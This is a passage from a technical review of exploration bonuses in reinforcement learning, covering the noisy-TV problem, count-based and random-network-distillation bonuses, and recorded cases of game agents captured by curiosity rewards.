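By contrast, a room that always shows the same one of 30 possible pictures yields a shrinking bonus. Suppose the model learns by counting: after N visits, it gives a picture that has appeared n times a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 30). The first visit also yields a bonus of 3.4, because the model initially gives all 30 pictures the same probability. The bonus falls to 1.29 after 10 visits, 0.25 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The bonuses total about 130 over the first thousand visits and only about 20 over the next thousand, while the television yields more than 3,400 in each thousand switches.

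In the corridor example with γ = 0.99, the threshold for a permanent bonus was about 0.0098 per step. If the bonus has a weight of 0.01 and the agent changes channel at every step, the television gives a bonus of 0.034 per step, more than three times the threshold, so an agent following the optimal policy never leaves. With the same weight, the bonus for seeing the room's picture again falls below the threshold after 17 visits. An agent that starts in the room should stay for those visits and then go to the goal.

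Squared error behaves in a similar way. Take a single pixel that is 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. If the model predicts q, its average squared error is

½q² + ½(1 − q)² = 0.25 + (q − 0.5)²

Training moves q to 0.5, which removes the second term. The prediction is then wrong by 0.5 whether the pixel shows 0 or 1, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. If the pixel were always 1, the same model would also start with an error of 0.25, but its error would fall to 0.01 once it predicted 0.9, and eventually to zero.

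Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a grid in which half the cells show 200 coin-toss pixels that change on every visit and the other half show fixed patterns. They measured error as an unsquared distance, so the lowest error a model can reach in the random half is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent that received the raw error as its bonus soon spent nearly all its time in the random half.

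Squared error and surprisal measure randomness differently. A pixel that flickers at random between 0.4 and 0.6 is as unpredictable as one that flickers between 0 and 1, and both have an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But the best prediction for either is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.01 for the first pixel and 0.25 for the second. The pull of a noisy source on an agent with a squared-error bonus therefore depends on how large the noise is in the chosen encoding.

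While the forward model is still poor, an unfamiliar room full of objects can easily produce a larger bonus than the television. As the model improves, the bonus from the rest of the environment shrinks while the television's stays the same, so the television becomes relatively more attractive. More exploration therefore makes the problem worse, at least until the agent finds the task reward.

### Four sources of error

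Randomness is only one reason for a prediction to fail. In their October 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues list four:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model is misspecified, which means that it lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the rule.
- The optimisation fails to find the best version of the model, even though the model could represent it.

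Only errors that come from a lack of data are useful for exploration, but the bonus depends on the total error, so the agent receives the same reward for an error from any of the four sources. Random network distillation avoids errors from randomness and misspecification by giving the predictor a fixed target that it can copy.

A deterministic world can still contain a noisy television if the agent's forward model cannot represent the world's rules. Suppose a lamp lights up when exactly one of two switches is up. A model that only adds up weighted inputs cannot represent this rule. If all four combinations of switches are equally common, its best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, the same as for a coin toss. A network with one more layer could learn the rule, and the bonus would vanish, so whether the lamp captures the agent depends on the model the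 designer chose.

Poor optimisation can have the same effect for a while. At first, the forward model of Stadie and colleagues did little more than predict that the next encoding would match the current one, and its errors were similar for most situations and actions. It began to identify new situations better only after about five rounds of training. That error went away, but if an optimiser stayed stuck, the agent would continue to receive bonuses for situations it had seen many times.

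A deterministic environment can remain permanently unpredictable to an agent that sees only part of it. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, studied this in simulated rooms where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. When the agent turns, its new view includes things that were not visible before, so a forward model that uses only the current view cannot predict them, however long it trains. The resulting error resembles the error caused by randomness, even though the room does not change.

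Inverse-dynamics features do not suppress this error, and Blad and colleagues argue that they partly encourage it. Turning is one of the easiest actions to identify from two successive views if the encoding keeps the layout of the room. The features that help the inverse model are then the ones the forward model cannot predict. The bonus keeps rewarding turns, so the agent turns more and crosses fewer rooms.

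If the model can remember earlier views, the agent still earns a bonus when it first sees what is behind it, but it soon stops earning one for turning back and forth. Memory can also supply missing information about motion. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) gave their forward model a memory because a single image does not show the momentum of a robot arm's joints. Memory cannot help with a television that changes channels at random, because the earlier channels contain no information about the next one.

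### What current systems use

The methods of 2017 and 2018 now serve mostly as points of comparison. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), for example, includes both ICM and RND among seven curiosity methods. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022), a successor from DeepMind, dropped the separate inverse task and used a single prediction loss to train the encoder and the forward model, and to compute the bonus. The model has a memory of earlier observations and predicts encodings produced by a slowly updated copy of its own encoder. BYOL-Explore outperformed both ICM and RND on hard exploration tasks, but its bonus is still a prediction error, and Jarrett and colleagues, also at DeepMind, used it as their main example of a method that randomness can trap.

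Many recent systems instead reward disagreement among several forward models. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a simulated car this way before giving it any driving task. Their agent uses DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on sequences imagined with that model. The bonus is the variance among the predictions of a group of small networks. With enough training on a random television, these networks should all converge on the same average prediction, so the bonus should shrink even though none of them can predict the next image. *SOMBRL* (2025) also adds such a group to DreamerV3 to measure the model's uncertainty. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) uses disagreement about future rewards, so that the agent favours uncertainty that may matter to its task.

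*Biased Dreams* (2026) reports that disagreement between the networks captures uncertainty about individual steps but does not reliably reflect the errors that build up when the agent imagines a long sequence of steps. These sequences tend to drift towards situations the model has seen often, where the networks agree even as their predictions move away from what would really happen.

Inverse dynamics is now more common as a way to learn an encoding than as part of a bonus. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses it to prevent the collapse described above, in which a model gives every observation the same encoding. But the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that many effective world models leave it out and that others give it only a light weight.

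Prediction error is still used, usually with a correction. Zarifis and colleagues found that raw error favoured large movements of a robot arm, because these change the encoding most and so tend to produce larger errors. They trained a second network to predict the normal error for a given situation and action. They then rewarded the robot only when the actual error exceeded this prediction, so a source whose error is always high yields little reward.

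## Count-based bonuses and the supply of new states

A forward model's error can stay high forever, but a count of past visits can only go up. In a small world, where the agent can keep a table with one entry per state, a common count-based bonus is

β/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the current one, and β scales the bonus. The agent receives β on the first visit, 0.1β on the hundredth and 0.01β on the ten-thousandth. Such an agent does not keep watching coin tosses for long. After 100 tosses, each side has come up about 50 times, so the bonus has fallen to about 0.14β, even though the next toss is as unpredictable as the first.

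*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out that this bonus does not reach zero at any finite count. Its effect on the task depends on how soon it becomes small enough for the agent to pursue the goal. In the corridor example, with γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 1, an agent should stay where it is as long as the bonus exceeds about 0.0098 per step. It should leave after 26 visits with β = 0.05 and after about 10,400 with β = 1, because the delay grows with the square of β.

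### Why the bonus is temporary in a finite world

The square root comes from the rate at which an average becomes more accurate with more samples. If an agent pulls a slot machine's lever n times, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the average payoff has at least a 95% probability of being within 1.36/√n of the true mean. That margin is 0.136 after 100 pulls and 0.0136 after 10,000. A bonus proportional to 1/√n shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty, and adding it to the average amounts to assuming that the machine is as good as the evidence allows.

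Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this idea from slot machines to worlds with many states. Their algorithm records how often the agent has taken each action a in each state s, the average reward R̂(s, a) that followed, and the proportion of times T̂(s'|s, a) that each next state s' followed. It then solves these equations for the value of every action in every state:

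Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s'|s, a) max Q(s', a') + β/√n(s, a)

The sum runs over the possible next states. Because the bonus enters the equation for each state, a bonus in one state also raises the value of the states that lead to it. The agent will therefore pass through familiar states to reach one where it can try an action it has rarely taken.

Strehl and Littman assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent always knows its current state, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the probabilities governing the world depend only on the current state and action and never change. Under these assumptions, and with β set to the value they prescribe, they prove that with high probability the agent's policy is within ε of optimal on all but a limited number of steps.

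The proof first shows that, with high probability, the bonus is large enough to keep every estimate at or above the true optimal value. After some number of visits m to a state–action pair, the estimates for that pair are accurate and the remaining bonus is too small to matter. If the agent's plan is unlikely to reach any pair with fewer than m visits, the plan is close to optimal. Otherwise, the agent may be giving up reward, but it is likely to visit an unfamiliar pair, and the supply of these is limited. With S states and A actions, there are S × A pairs, and each needs only m visits.

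The bonus can stay above zero without doing harm. The algorithm ignores data after the mth visit to a state-action pair, so the count stops at m and the bonus stays at β/√m. m is chosen large enough that the leftover bonuses, summed over the whole future, change a policy's value by at most a fraction of ε.

A bonus that fades faster can lead an agent to stop trying an action after a few unlucky results. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng's 2009 result that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/n can have this kind of guarantee.

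The guarantee is also weak in practice. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Strehl and Littman's limit on the number of poor steps is

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

For 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 40 trillion steps. By the same rough calculation, the best lower bound they cite is 40,000 steps, so the true requirement may be far smaller. Their β is also large: in this example it would be about 37, though no single reward exceeds 1, and the bonus would take about 1,400 visits to fall below 1. The theorem limits the number of poor steps but not when they occur, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the world and will make new mistakes there.

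*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) notes that algorithms with such guarantees often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. Researchers who test them usually tune the parameters, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Counting in large worlds

Counting fails when the agent almost never sees the same state twice. In a video game, a single moving object can make each screen different from every earlier one, so every count is 0 before the visit and 1 after it. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which can be above zero for a new screen if that screen resembles ones the agent has already seen.

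They start with a density model, which gives each screen x a probability based on the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability before the model trains on x, and ρ' the probability after it has trained on x once more. If the model were simply counting, with N past occurrences of x among n screens, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ') / (ρ' − ρ)

Suppose the model gives two screens the same probability, 0.01. If one more viewing of each raises the first to 0.0198 and the second to only 0.01099, their pseudo-counts are 1 and 10. The model has more evidence about the second screen, so another viewing changes that screen's probability less.

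Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero the first time the chicken got there, and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count. The pseudo-counts were a fraction of the true counts, and that fraction differed between events. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent given a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

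Whether this bonus fades depends on how the density model learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which used a neural network called PixelCNN as the density model, notes that the theory requires the model's learning rate to decay over time. If a simple model instead responds to each screen by moving that screen's probability a fixed fraction α of the way towards 1, and all other probabilities the same fraction of the way towards 0, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − α)/α. With α fixed at 0.01, the pseudo-count can never exceed 99, however many times the agent sees the screen, so the bonus never falls below about a tenth of β. A designer could therefore create a permanent bonus even in a world with only a few states.

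Hashing is a cruder alternative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method from 2017 that converts each state into a short code and counts the codes in a table. The code's length limits the supply of new states. There are only 256 possible 8-bit codes, so 10,000 random images would produce each code about 39 times and the bonus would fall to about 0.16β. But the same 256 codes would have to cover every room in the building, so the agent would receive little or no bonus for a new room that shared a code with an old one.

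### Random network distillation

RND avoids both density models and tables. Burda and colleagues proposed the method, which uses two neural networks:

1. Before training, the designer gives the target network random weights and freezes them. The target turns any observation x into a list of numbers, f(x).
2. A second network, the predictor, starts with different weights and produces its own list, g(x).
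3. When the agent makes an observation, it receives a bonus equal to the squared distance between the lists, ‖g(x) − f(x)‖².
4. The predictor trains on the agent's observations to reduce this distance.

The target gives the predictor an arbitrary output to learn for each observation, and the remaining error indicates how much the predictor has trained on similar observations. Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of images of another digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training images of that digit increased.

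RND's target network is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same observation. If a television shows one of two pictures depending on a coin toss, a forward model has to predict the picture before the toss, while RND's predictor receives the picture afterwards and only has to reproduce the target's output for it. The predictor can learn the outputs for both pictures, and the bonus then goes to zero. The two networks can also have the same design, in which case at least one setting of the predictor's weights matches the target exactly.

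One objection to random network distillation (RND) is that a predictor good enough to copy the target everywhere would leave no bonus for places the agent had never been. In the digit experiment, ordinary training did not generalise that far. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason. It proves that RND's expected error, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, matches the variance among the predictions of many separately initialised networks, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. The error disappears on the training data and generally remains elsewhere. Real predictors are finite and still learning while the agent explores, so the result describes them only approximately.

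### Endless novelty

RND removes the prediction error caused by randomness in which observation comes next, but it doesn't help when the observations keep being new. Suppose a television shows one of 10,000 images at random on each step. After 10,000 steps it has shown each image about once on average, and about 37% of them have not appeared. The expected count-based bonus for the next image is about 0.77β, whereas a room that always looks the same would give 0.01β after 10,000 visits. The television's bonus falls to about 0.1β after a million steps and takes 100 million steps to reach 0.01β.

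The table applies this to the corridor, with β = 0.05 and the same threshold of 0.0098.

| What the agent sees | Bonus after 10,000 steps | Steps before it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| One unchanging picture | 0.0005 | 26 |
| A television with 100 images | 0.005 | About 2,600 |
| A television with 10,000 images | 0.039 | About 260,000 |
| A television that never repeats an image | 0.05 | Never |

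A television with a finite set of images delays the agent for a time proportional to the number of images. If the television has an endless supply of new images, the bonus is β on every step, and any β above 0.0098 captures the agent. Strehl and Littman's guarantee does not apply to the endless television because the number of states is infinite. In an experiment of a million steps, a researcher could not easily distinguish the endless television from one with ten million images.

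Count-based bonuses can trap an agent at a source of endless new states, even if those states are predictable, while prediction-error bonuses can trap it at a source that stays unpredictable, even if its states repeat. The coin-toss television is unpredictable but has only two pictures, so it captures an agent with a prediction-error bonus, but a count-based bonus soon fades. A display that counts upwards can capture a count-based agent because every number is new, although a forward model that has learned to add can predict each one. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, suspected that something similar happened in the Atari game Pitfall!, where an on-screen timer creates many more distinct screens within a single room. Static on a television is both new and unpredictable, so it can attract either kind of agent.

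Badia and colleagues also built a maze in which each piece of wall changes randomly among five colours at every step. With 200 pieces of wall there would be about 10^140 possible colourings, so an agent is unlikely ever to see the same screen twice. An RND agent learned to avoid touching the walls, which ended the episode, but it did not explore, since moving back and forth between two positions produced new screens. An agent with inverse-dynamics features, which are trained to identify the agent's actions, searched each branch of the maze in turn because the colours did not help with that identification. The experiment had no task reward, so it shows that endless novelty can attract an agent but does not demonstrate capture.

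Even a small variety of observations can distort an agent's choices. If an agent spends T steps on one state, its bonuses add up to about 2β√T. If it spreads those steps evenly over M states, they add up to about 2β√(MT), so the total for four states is twice the total for one. Viteri and colleagues analysed a count bonus on their machine with the alarm and the random display, which has only four possible observations. For any finite horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy with the highest total bonus keeps the display running and skips the action that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. Over an infinite horizon the preference disappears, but only because every policy has an infinite total and an average of zero per step.

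Lidayan and colleagues classify count-based bonuses as signals of the value of information, but an agent also earns a bonus for seeing a new image on a television, which adds no such value.

### Novelty counted afresh in each episode

All these bonuses measure lifetime novelty, which depends on everything the agent has seen during training. An episodic bonus, like the one in the key-and-door task, counts only visits since the current episode began, so it fades within each episode but not over the course of training. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune with first separating the two kinds of novelty.

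Designers accept a permanent bonus because a lifetime bonus can run out too soon. Badia and colleagues point out that once a state is no longer novel, the agent has no incentive to return, even if it could learn more by doing so. For example, the bonus for visiting a room may run out long before the agent has found the key to the room's far door.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two types of bonus in a game where the agent crosses six rooms with deadly lava walls to reach a goal. Both bonuses used counts of the agent's position. The researchers varied how many maps the game drew from at the start of each episode, and averaged the reward over five runs.

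| Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Endless | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With many maps, a lifetime count of positions treats the top-left corner as familiar even when the agent has never seen what this map has there. The agent runs out of new positions even though it keeps getting new maps. How much novelty a world contains depends on what the designer chooses to count. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifetime bonus scored 0.99 on endless maps and the episodic bonus scored 0.59.

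The episodic bonus can also fail, because it doesn't shrink from one episode to the next. Suppose a fixed world has ten corridors, only one of which ends in a reward, and an episode is just long enough to cross one. Every corridor gives the same episodic bonus each time, so the agent can settle on any of them and has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right one. A lifetime bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a corridor, so the agent moves on to another. In a game with this structure, the lifetime bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10, with results that varied widely between runs.

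Never Give Up, which Badia and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, combined the two. Its episodic part stores an encoding of every observation in the current episode and gives a larger bonus the less the new observation resembles its nearest neighbours in that memory. Its lifetime part is a factor α, computed from RND's error, that multiplies the episodic bonus:

bonus = episodic bonus × min(max(α, 1), 5)

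The factor can raise the bonus up to fivefold in unfamiliar places. As the agent learns, the factor falls to 1 but no lower, so the episodic bonus remains intact. Badia and colleagues state that the bonus "does not vanish over time", so it will always partly drive a policy trained with it.

Badia and colleagues tested an agent with one policy and a bonus weight of 0.3. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it averaged −9.4, while the underlying agent without the bonus averaged 20.9. They suggest that the bonus can be completely misaligned with a game's goal. A permanent bonus isn't harmful in every game, since the same single-policy agent did much better than the underlying agent in Q*bert. To limit the damage, they trained a family of policies with different bonus weights. The policy with a weight of zero scored 19.6 in Pong.

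*Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021) reports that Agent57, the successor to Never Give Up, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. Later methods kept the episodic count but changed what it measures. NovelD gives a bonus only when RND's error rises from one step to the next and the agent is visiting the state for the first time in the episode. E3B extends episodic counts to continuous encodings learned by inverse dynamics, and gives a larger bonus when the current encoding is less similar to those from earlier in the episode. Henaff and colleagues multiplied E3B's bonus by RND's and obtained the best results to date on a set of 16 games.

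In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) measured the downside of such bonuses when the task reward is already informative. Their agents had to discover an invisible path by trial and error and remember it, since a wrong step sent them back to the start. With a reward only at the end, E3B raised the success rate of an agent with one type of memory network from 0.16 to 0.56. Adding a small penalty for each wrong step left the best policy unchanged, but the success rate of every agent without a bonus fell to zero. Either bonus restored most of the success.

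The result reversed when the task gave a reward for each new step along the path. The same agent then succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus, 61% with E3B and 78% with NovelD. The difference between NovelD and no bonus was within the variation between runs. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing, because E3B adds a bonus at every step and so competes with the task reward throughout the episode, while NovelD adds one only on first visits.

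## Recorded cases of agents held by a bonus

Almost all the recorded cases come from video games and simulated mazes. In each, the agent got stuck on a source of noise, a dangerous situation it had rarely met, or a game it could prolong. In several of the best-known cases the agent had no task reward, so the scores of agents that had both a task reward and a bonus are stronger evidence that a bonus can distract an agent from its task.

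### The television maze

Burda and colleagues built their television maze in August 2018 because they had not seen randomness trap an agent in any of the games they tested. They added a television to the nine-room building, where the agent without a bonus never found the goal, and gave the agent an action that changes the channel at random. Its other actions were moving forward, turning 15 degrees left or right, and doing nothing.

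The television drastically slowed the curious agents. In the runs where agents still learned to reach the goal consistently, the goal, once found, evidently rewarded them more than the television did.

The researchers put the television in the maze and gave the agent a button to control it, so the experiment shows that a television can capture an agent, but not how often an agent would come across something like it.

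### Sticky actions as a natural noisy television

Two months later, the same group reported a trap that no one had designed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through a dungeon with 24 rooms on its first level, collecting keys and avoiding enemies. Atari games are largely deterministic, so an agent could succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. Researchers prevent this with sticky actions, where the game randomly ignores the agent's latest choice and repeats the previous action. In its account of the work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, OpenAI notes that sticky actions also make movement between rooms unpredictable.

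Burda and colleagues found that an agent with a bonus for forward-model error was moving back and forth between two rooms by the end of training. Near the edge of a room, one more step might take the agent into the next room or leave it where it was, and the forward model could not predict which.

A simple case shows why the edge pays so well. Suppose the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, and the agent walks right but turns back one step before the edge. With probability 1/4 the game repeats the step to the right and the agent crosses. If the encodings of the two rooms are a distance d apart, the best prediction lies a quarter of the way between them, and the average squared error is

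¼ × ¾ × d² ≈ 0.19d²

Further training cannot reduce this error. In the middle of a room, a repeated action shifts the character by only a few pixels, so the two possible outcomes look alike and the error is small. Sticky actions add the same randomness everywhere, but the bonus is large only where that randomness changes the whole screen.

The comparison with RND was unusually well controlled. Burda and colleagues kept the rest of the system fixed and changed only the prediction problem, so that the second predictor had to forecast the fixed network's output for an observation it had not yet received. A further agent received no bonus at all. These were the final average scores on six games with sparse rewards:

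| Game | No bonus | Forward-model error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |

The Montezuma's Revenge result is probably the clearest recorded case of capture. The agent collected 2,497 points of task reward without a bonus and less than a sixth of that with one, and the researchers saw what it was doing instead. They noticed similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall!, but in those games the agent scored little or nothing even without a bonus, so it had little score to lose.

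In Venture, the same flawed bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712, above the human average. A prediction-error bonus can therefore lead an agent to the task reward in one game but cause it to neglect that reward in another.

Later results suggest that the trap depended heavily on sticky actions. In 2022, Guo and colleagues trained BYOL-Explore, whose bonus is also a prediction error, on Montezuma's Revenge without any task reward. Its best score during training was 5,147, above the human average, compared with 2,306 for RND and 2.68 for the inverse-dynamics method ICM. According to Jarrett and colleagues, BYOL-Explore achieved its original performance without sticky actions. They modified it to ignore noise. The modified version explored the game better than the original with sticky actions and matched the original's performance without them.

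The 2018 scores also no longer reflect what exploration methods can do in this game. Within weeks of the RND paper, Stanley and Clune (2018) announced in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that another method had solved the game.

### Noise in unmodified environments

The August 2018 report of no television effect in ordinary games was too favourable. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, noticed a natural trap in published gameplay videos of an agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity. The game was Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks, avoids the police and can drop dynamite. The car can leave a maze through the side of the screen, and each time it leaves or enters, the game puts the banks in new random places.

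The agent, trained on the bonus alone, kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, so both kept producing a bonus. This also happened to earn a high score, because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues therefore counted how many pixels of the maze the car crossed in an episode. This number fell sharply as the score rose. When they removed the estimated noise from the bonus, the car covered more of the maze but scored poorly. The agent had no task reward, so this is attraction, not capture. Still, a table of scores can miss a trap like this one, because the trap raised the score.

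OpenAI reported that in the game Bowling, an agent trained on curiosity alone played better than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score. It suggested that the agent was attracted to the scoreboard because it flashes unpredictably after a strike. If so, the scoreboard acted as a noisy TV that the agent could set off by bowling strikes.

A bonus can trap an agent even without real randomness. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find a goal in the 3D mazes of DMLab, a set of simulated environments whose layouts change between episodes. The standard controls include eight ways of moving and a button that fires a laser-like gadget. The gadget is useless for finding the goal, but earlier work on DMLab gave it to agents for every task, so the researchers had not added it to cause trouble.

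The agent with the ICM bonus learned to fire persistently. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that it tagged walls instead of searching the maze because each shot produced a large prediction error. In theory a model could predict the result of a shot, but this apparently requires more knowledge of the simulated physics than the agent's model could acquire. The error came from the model's limits, and it kept the agent occupied just as well as a TV showing random images would.

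This agent also had a task reward. In test mazes where that reward was very sparse, it reached the goal at most half as often as an agent with the bonus that Savinov and colleagues proposed, after the same amount of experience. When neither agent had a task reward, the ICM agent covered at most a quarter as much area as the other agent. The two agents had different bonuses, so wall-tagging may not explain the whole gap. Savinov and colleagues had first confirmed that their copy of ICM worked correctly by testing it in an older maze where the agent could only move forward and turn.

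### Noise and novelty in tests from 2021 to 2026

Most recent cases come from tests that researchers set up to demonstrate a remedy, using noise they knew would defeat the older bonuses. *CIG*, for example, alters a set of grid worlds so that the "drop" action, which does nothing for the task, fills part of the image with fresh noise. The agent can therefore produce new noise at any time.

RND has repeatedly failed such tests, although OpenAI described it in 2018 as immune to the noisy-TV problem. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the screen with a random photograph, both RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity were vulnerable. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries a television that shows new white noise whenever the agent chooses to watch. Watching produced RND's largest bonuses, and the RND agent did no better at the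 task than an agent without a bonus. RND failed in the same way when Bhaskara and Wang gave it the random pixels of their grid world in 2026, because every visit to a noisy cell produced a pattern that the predictor had not seen.

The 2025 noisy-room experiment gives the most detailed picture of partial capture. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* used a four-room maze, with the start in the top-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. Each observation included an extra number, which was always 0 except in the bottom-left room, where the environment drew it at random between 0 and 11 on every step. One agent received a reward for reaching the goal, weighted 2, and an RND bonus, weighted 1. The other used SGCRL, which has no separate bonus and directs the agent towards states whose learned encoding resembles that of the goal.

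The RND agent stayed in the noisy room two to four times as long as SGCRL did, and so also passed through many more states. The researchers divided the maze into cells, treating different values of the random number as different cells. Of the resulting 371 cells, RND visited 91% and SGCRL visited 36%. Without the noise, there were only 121 cells, and SGCRL visited more of them (90%) than RND did (82%).

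The noise harmed task performance much less than these differences suggest. Without noise, the RND agent succeeded in 90% of attempts and SGCRL in 98%, and the noise lowered the two rates by similar amounts. The comparison also involves two different learning methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. It would have helped to test an agent with the same learning algorithm and no bonus, although that agent might never have found the goal.

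In a companion test, new states were enough to attract the RND agent even without noise. The researchers removed the randomness and let the agent control the extra number, as if it could fly up and down in a maze where both the start and the goal are on the ground. The number was perfectly predictable and irrelevant to the task, but RND still covered 65% of the 1,331 cells, compared with 40% for SGCRL.

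### Rare and dangerous states

After collecting all the rewards it could reliably obtain, the RND agent that scored 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge often kept interacting with things that could kill it. Burda and colleagues describe it jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations, such as being beside a skull, are hard to reach and so are rare in the agent's past experience. If an agent spends one step in a thousand beside a skull, then after a million steps it has about 1,000 visits there and 999,000 elsewhere. If the safe steps all looked alike, a bonus of β/√n, where n is the number of visits, would be about 0.032β beside the skull and 0.001β elsewhere, a ratio of more than thirty. RND's error should follow a similar pattern.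 Consistent with this, the bonus that Burda and colleagues recorded over one episode spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

Two features of their design may have made the behaviour more attractive. The agent's estimate of future bonuses continued past "game over", so dying set it back only by the time needed to return through familiar rooms. Rescaling the bonus would also have restored its overall size as it shrank everywhere, keeping the skull's bonus large enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

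However, jumping over the skull also gives the agent data about it. The skull should therefore eventually stop attracting the agent, unlike a random television, at least if the predictor can learn all the positions that the agent and the skull can take. The paper does not report whether the behaviour faded.

It is also unclear whether jumping over skulls lost the agent many points. The agent began doing it only after collecting the rewards it could reliably get, and the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Burda and colleagues give a different reason why it didn't finish the level more often. The level has six doors but only four keys, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. To save keys for those two, the agent has to leave two easier doors closed and give up the immediate points for opening them, and its bonus for saving the keys was too small to make up for that loss. The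 jumping may have taken time from the search for this strategy, but the agent seems not to have learned a better use for that time.

### Endless play

An agent can also prolong a game because continuing to play earns more bonus than finishing. In Burda and colleagues' August 2018 study, one agent controlled both paddles in Pong and received a bonus for prediction error. It learned to keep the ball in play, and its rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. After a certain number of steps, the emulator began to cycle randomly through background colours, like a noisy TV, and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

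Since the agent played both sides, it could not win or lose, and the long rallies were a neutral or even impressive result. The same study also ran a curious agent against the game's built-in opponent, where winning was possible. The episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, so the researchers concluded that the agent was maximising bounces rather than points.

The researchers had designed these experiments so that the end of a game carried no special meaning for the agent. Losing took it back to the start, where it had been many times and could predict what would happen. In Breakout, the longer the agent kept hitting the ball, the more complicated the pattern of remaining bricks became, while losing all its lives restored the familiar full wall. Staying alive therefore earned the agent both more bonus and more points. In Pong, by contrast, a long rally earns no points until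 someone misses.

Neither Pong agent had a task reward. The closest case with a task reward is the Never Give Up agent of Badia and colleagues. Its single-policy version did far worse in Pong with a permanent bonus than the underlying agent did without one. That drop is much stronger evidence that a bonus can keep an agent from winning. However, its score of −9.4 means the opponent won most of the points, so the agent's behavior hurt its score more than prolonging rallies it could have won would have.

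### Robots

There is less evidence from robots, and much of it favours bonuses. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that could move a ball by using a joystick. Random movements would rarely have touched the joystick, so the robot would almost never have earned a reward for moving the ball. Instead, it set itself many goals and chose which to practise. It concentrated first on moving its hand, and within a few hours it had learned to move the ball, although nobody had marked that task as more important than the others.

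*Bayesian Curiosity for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained policies for a six-jointed robot arm to reach and grasp, mostly in simulation, with a final task on a real arm. When the agents received visual input, which contained far more potential distractions, those with intrinsic rewards improved, while the agent without them got worse.

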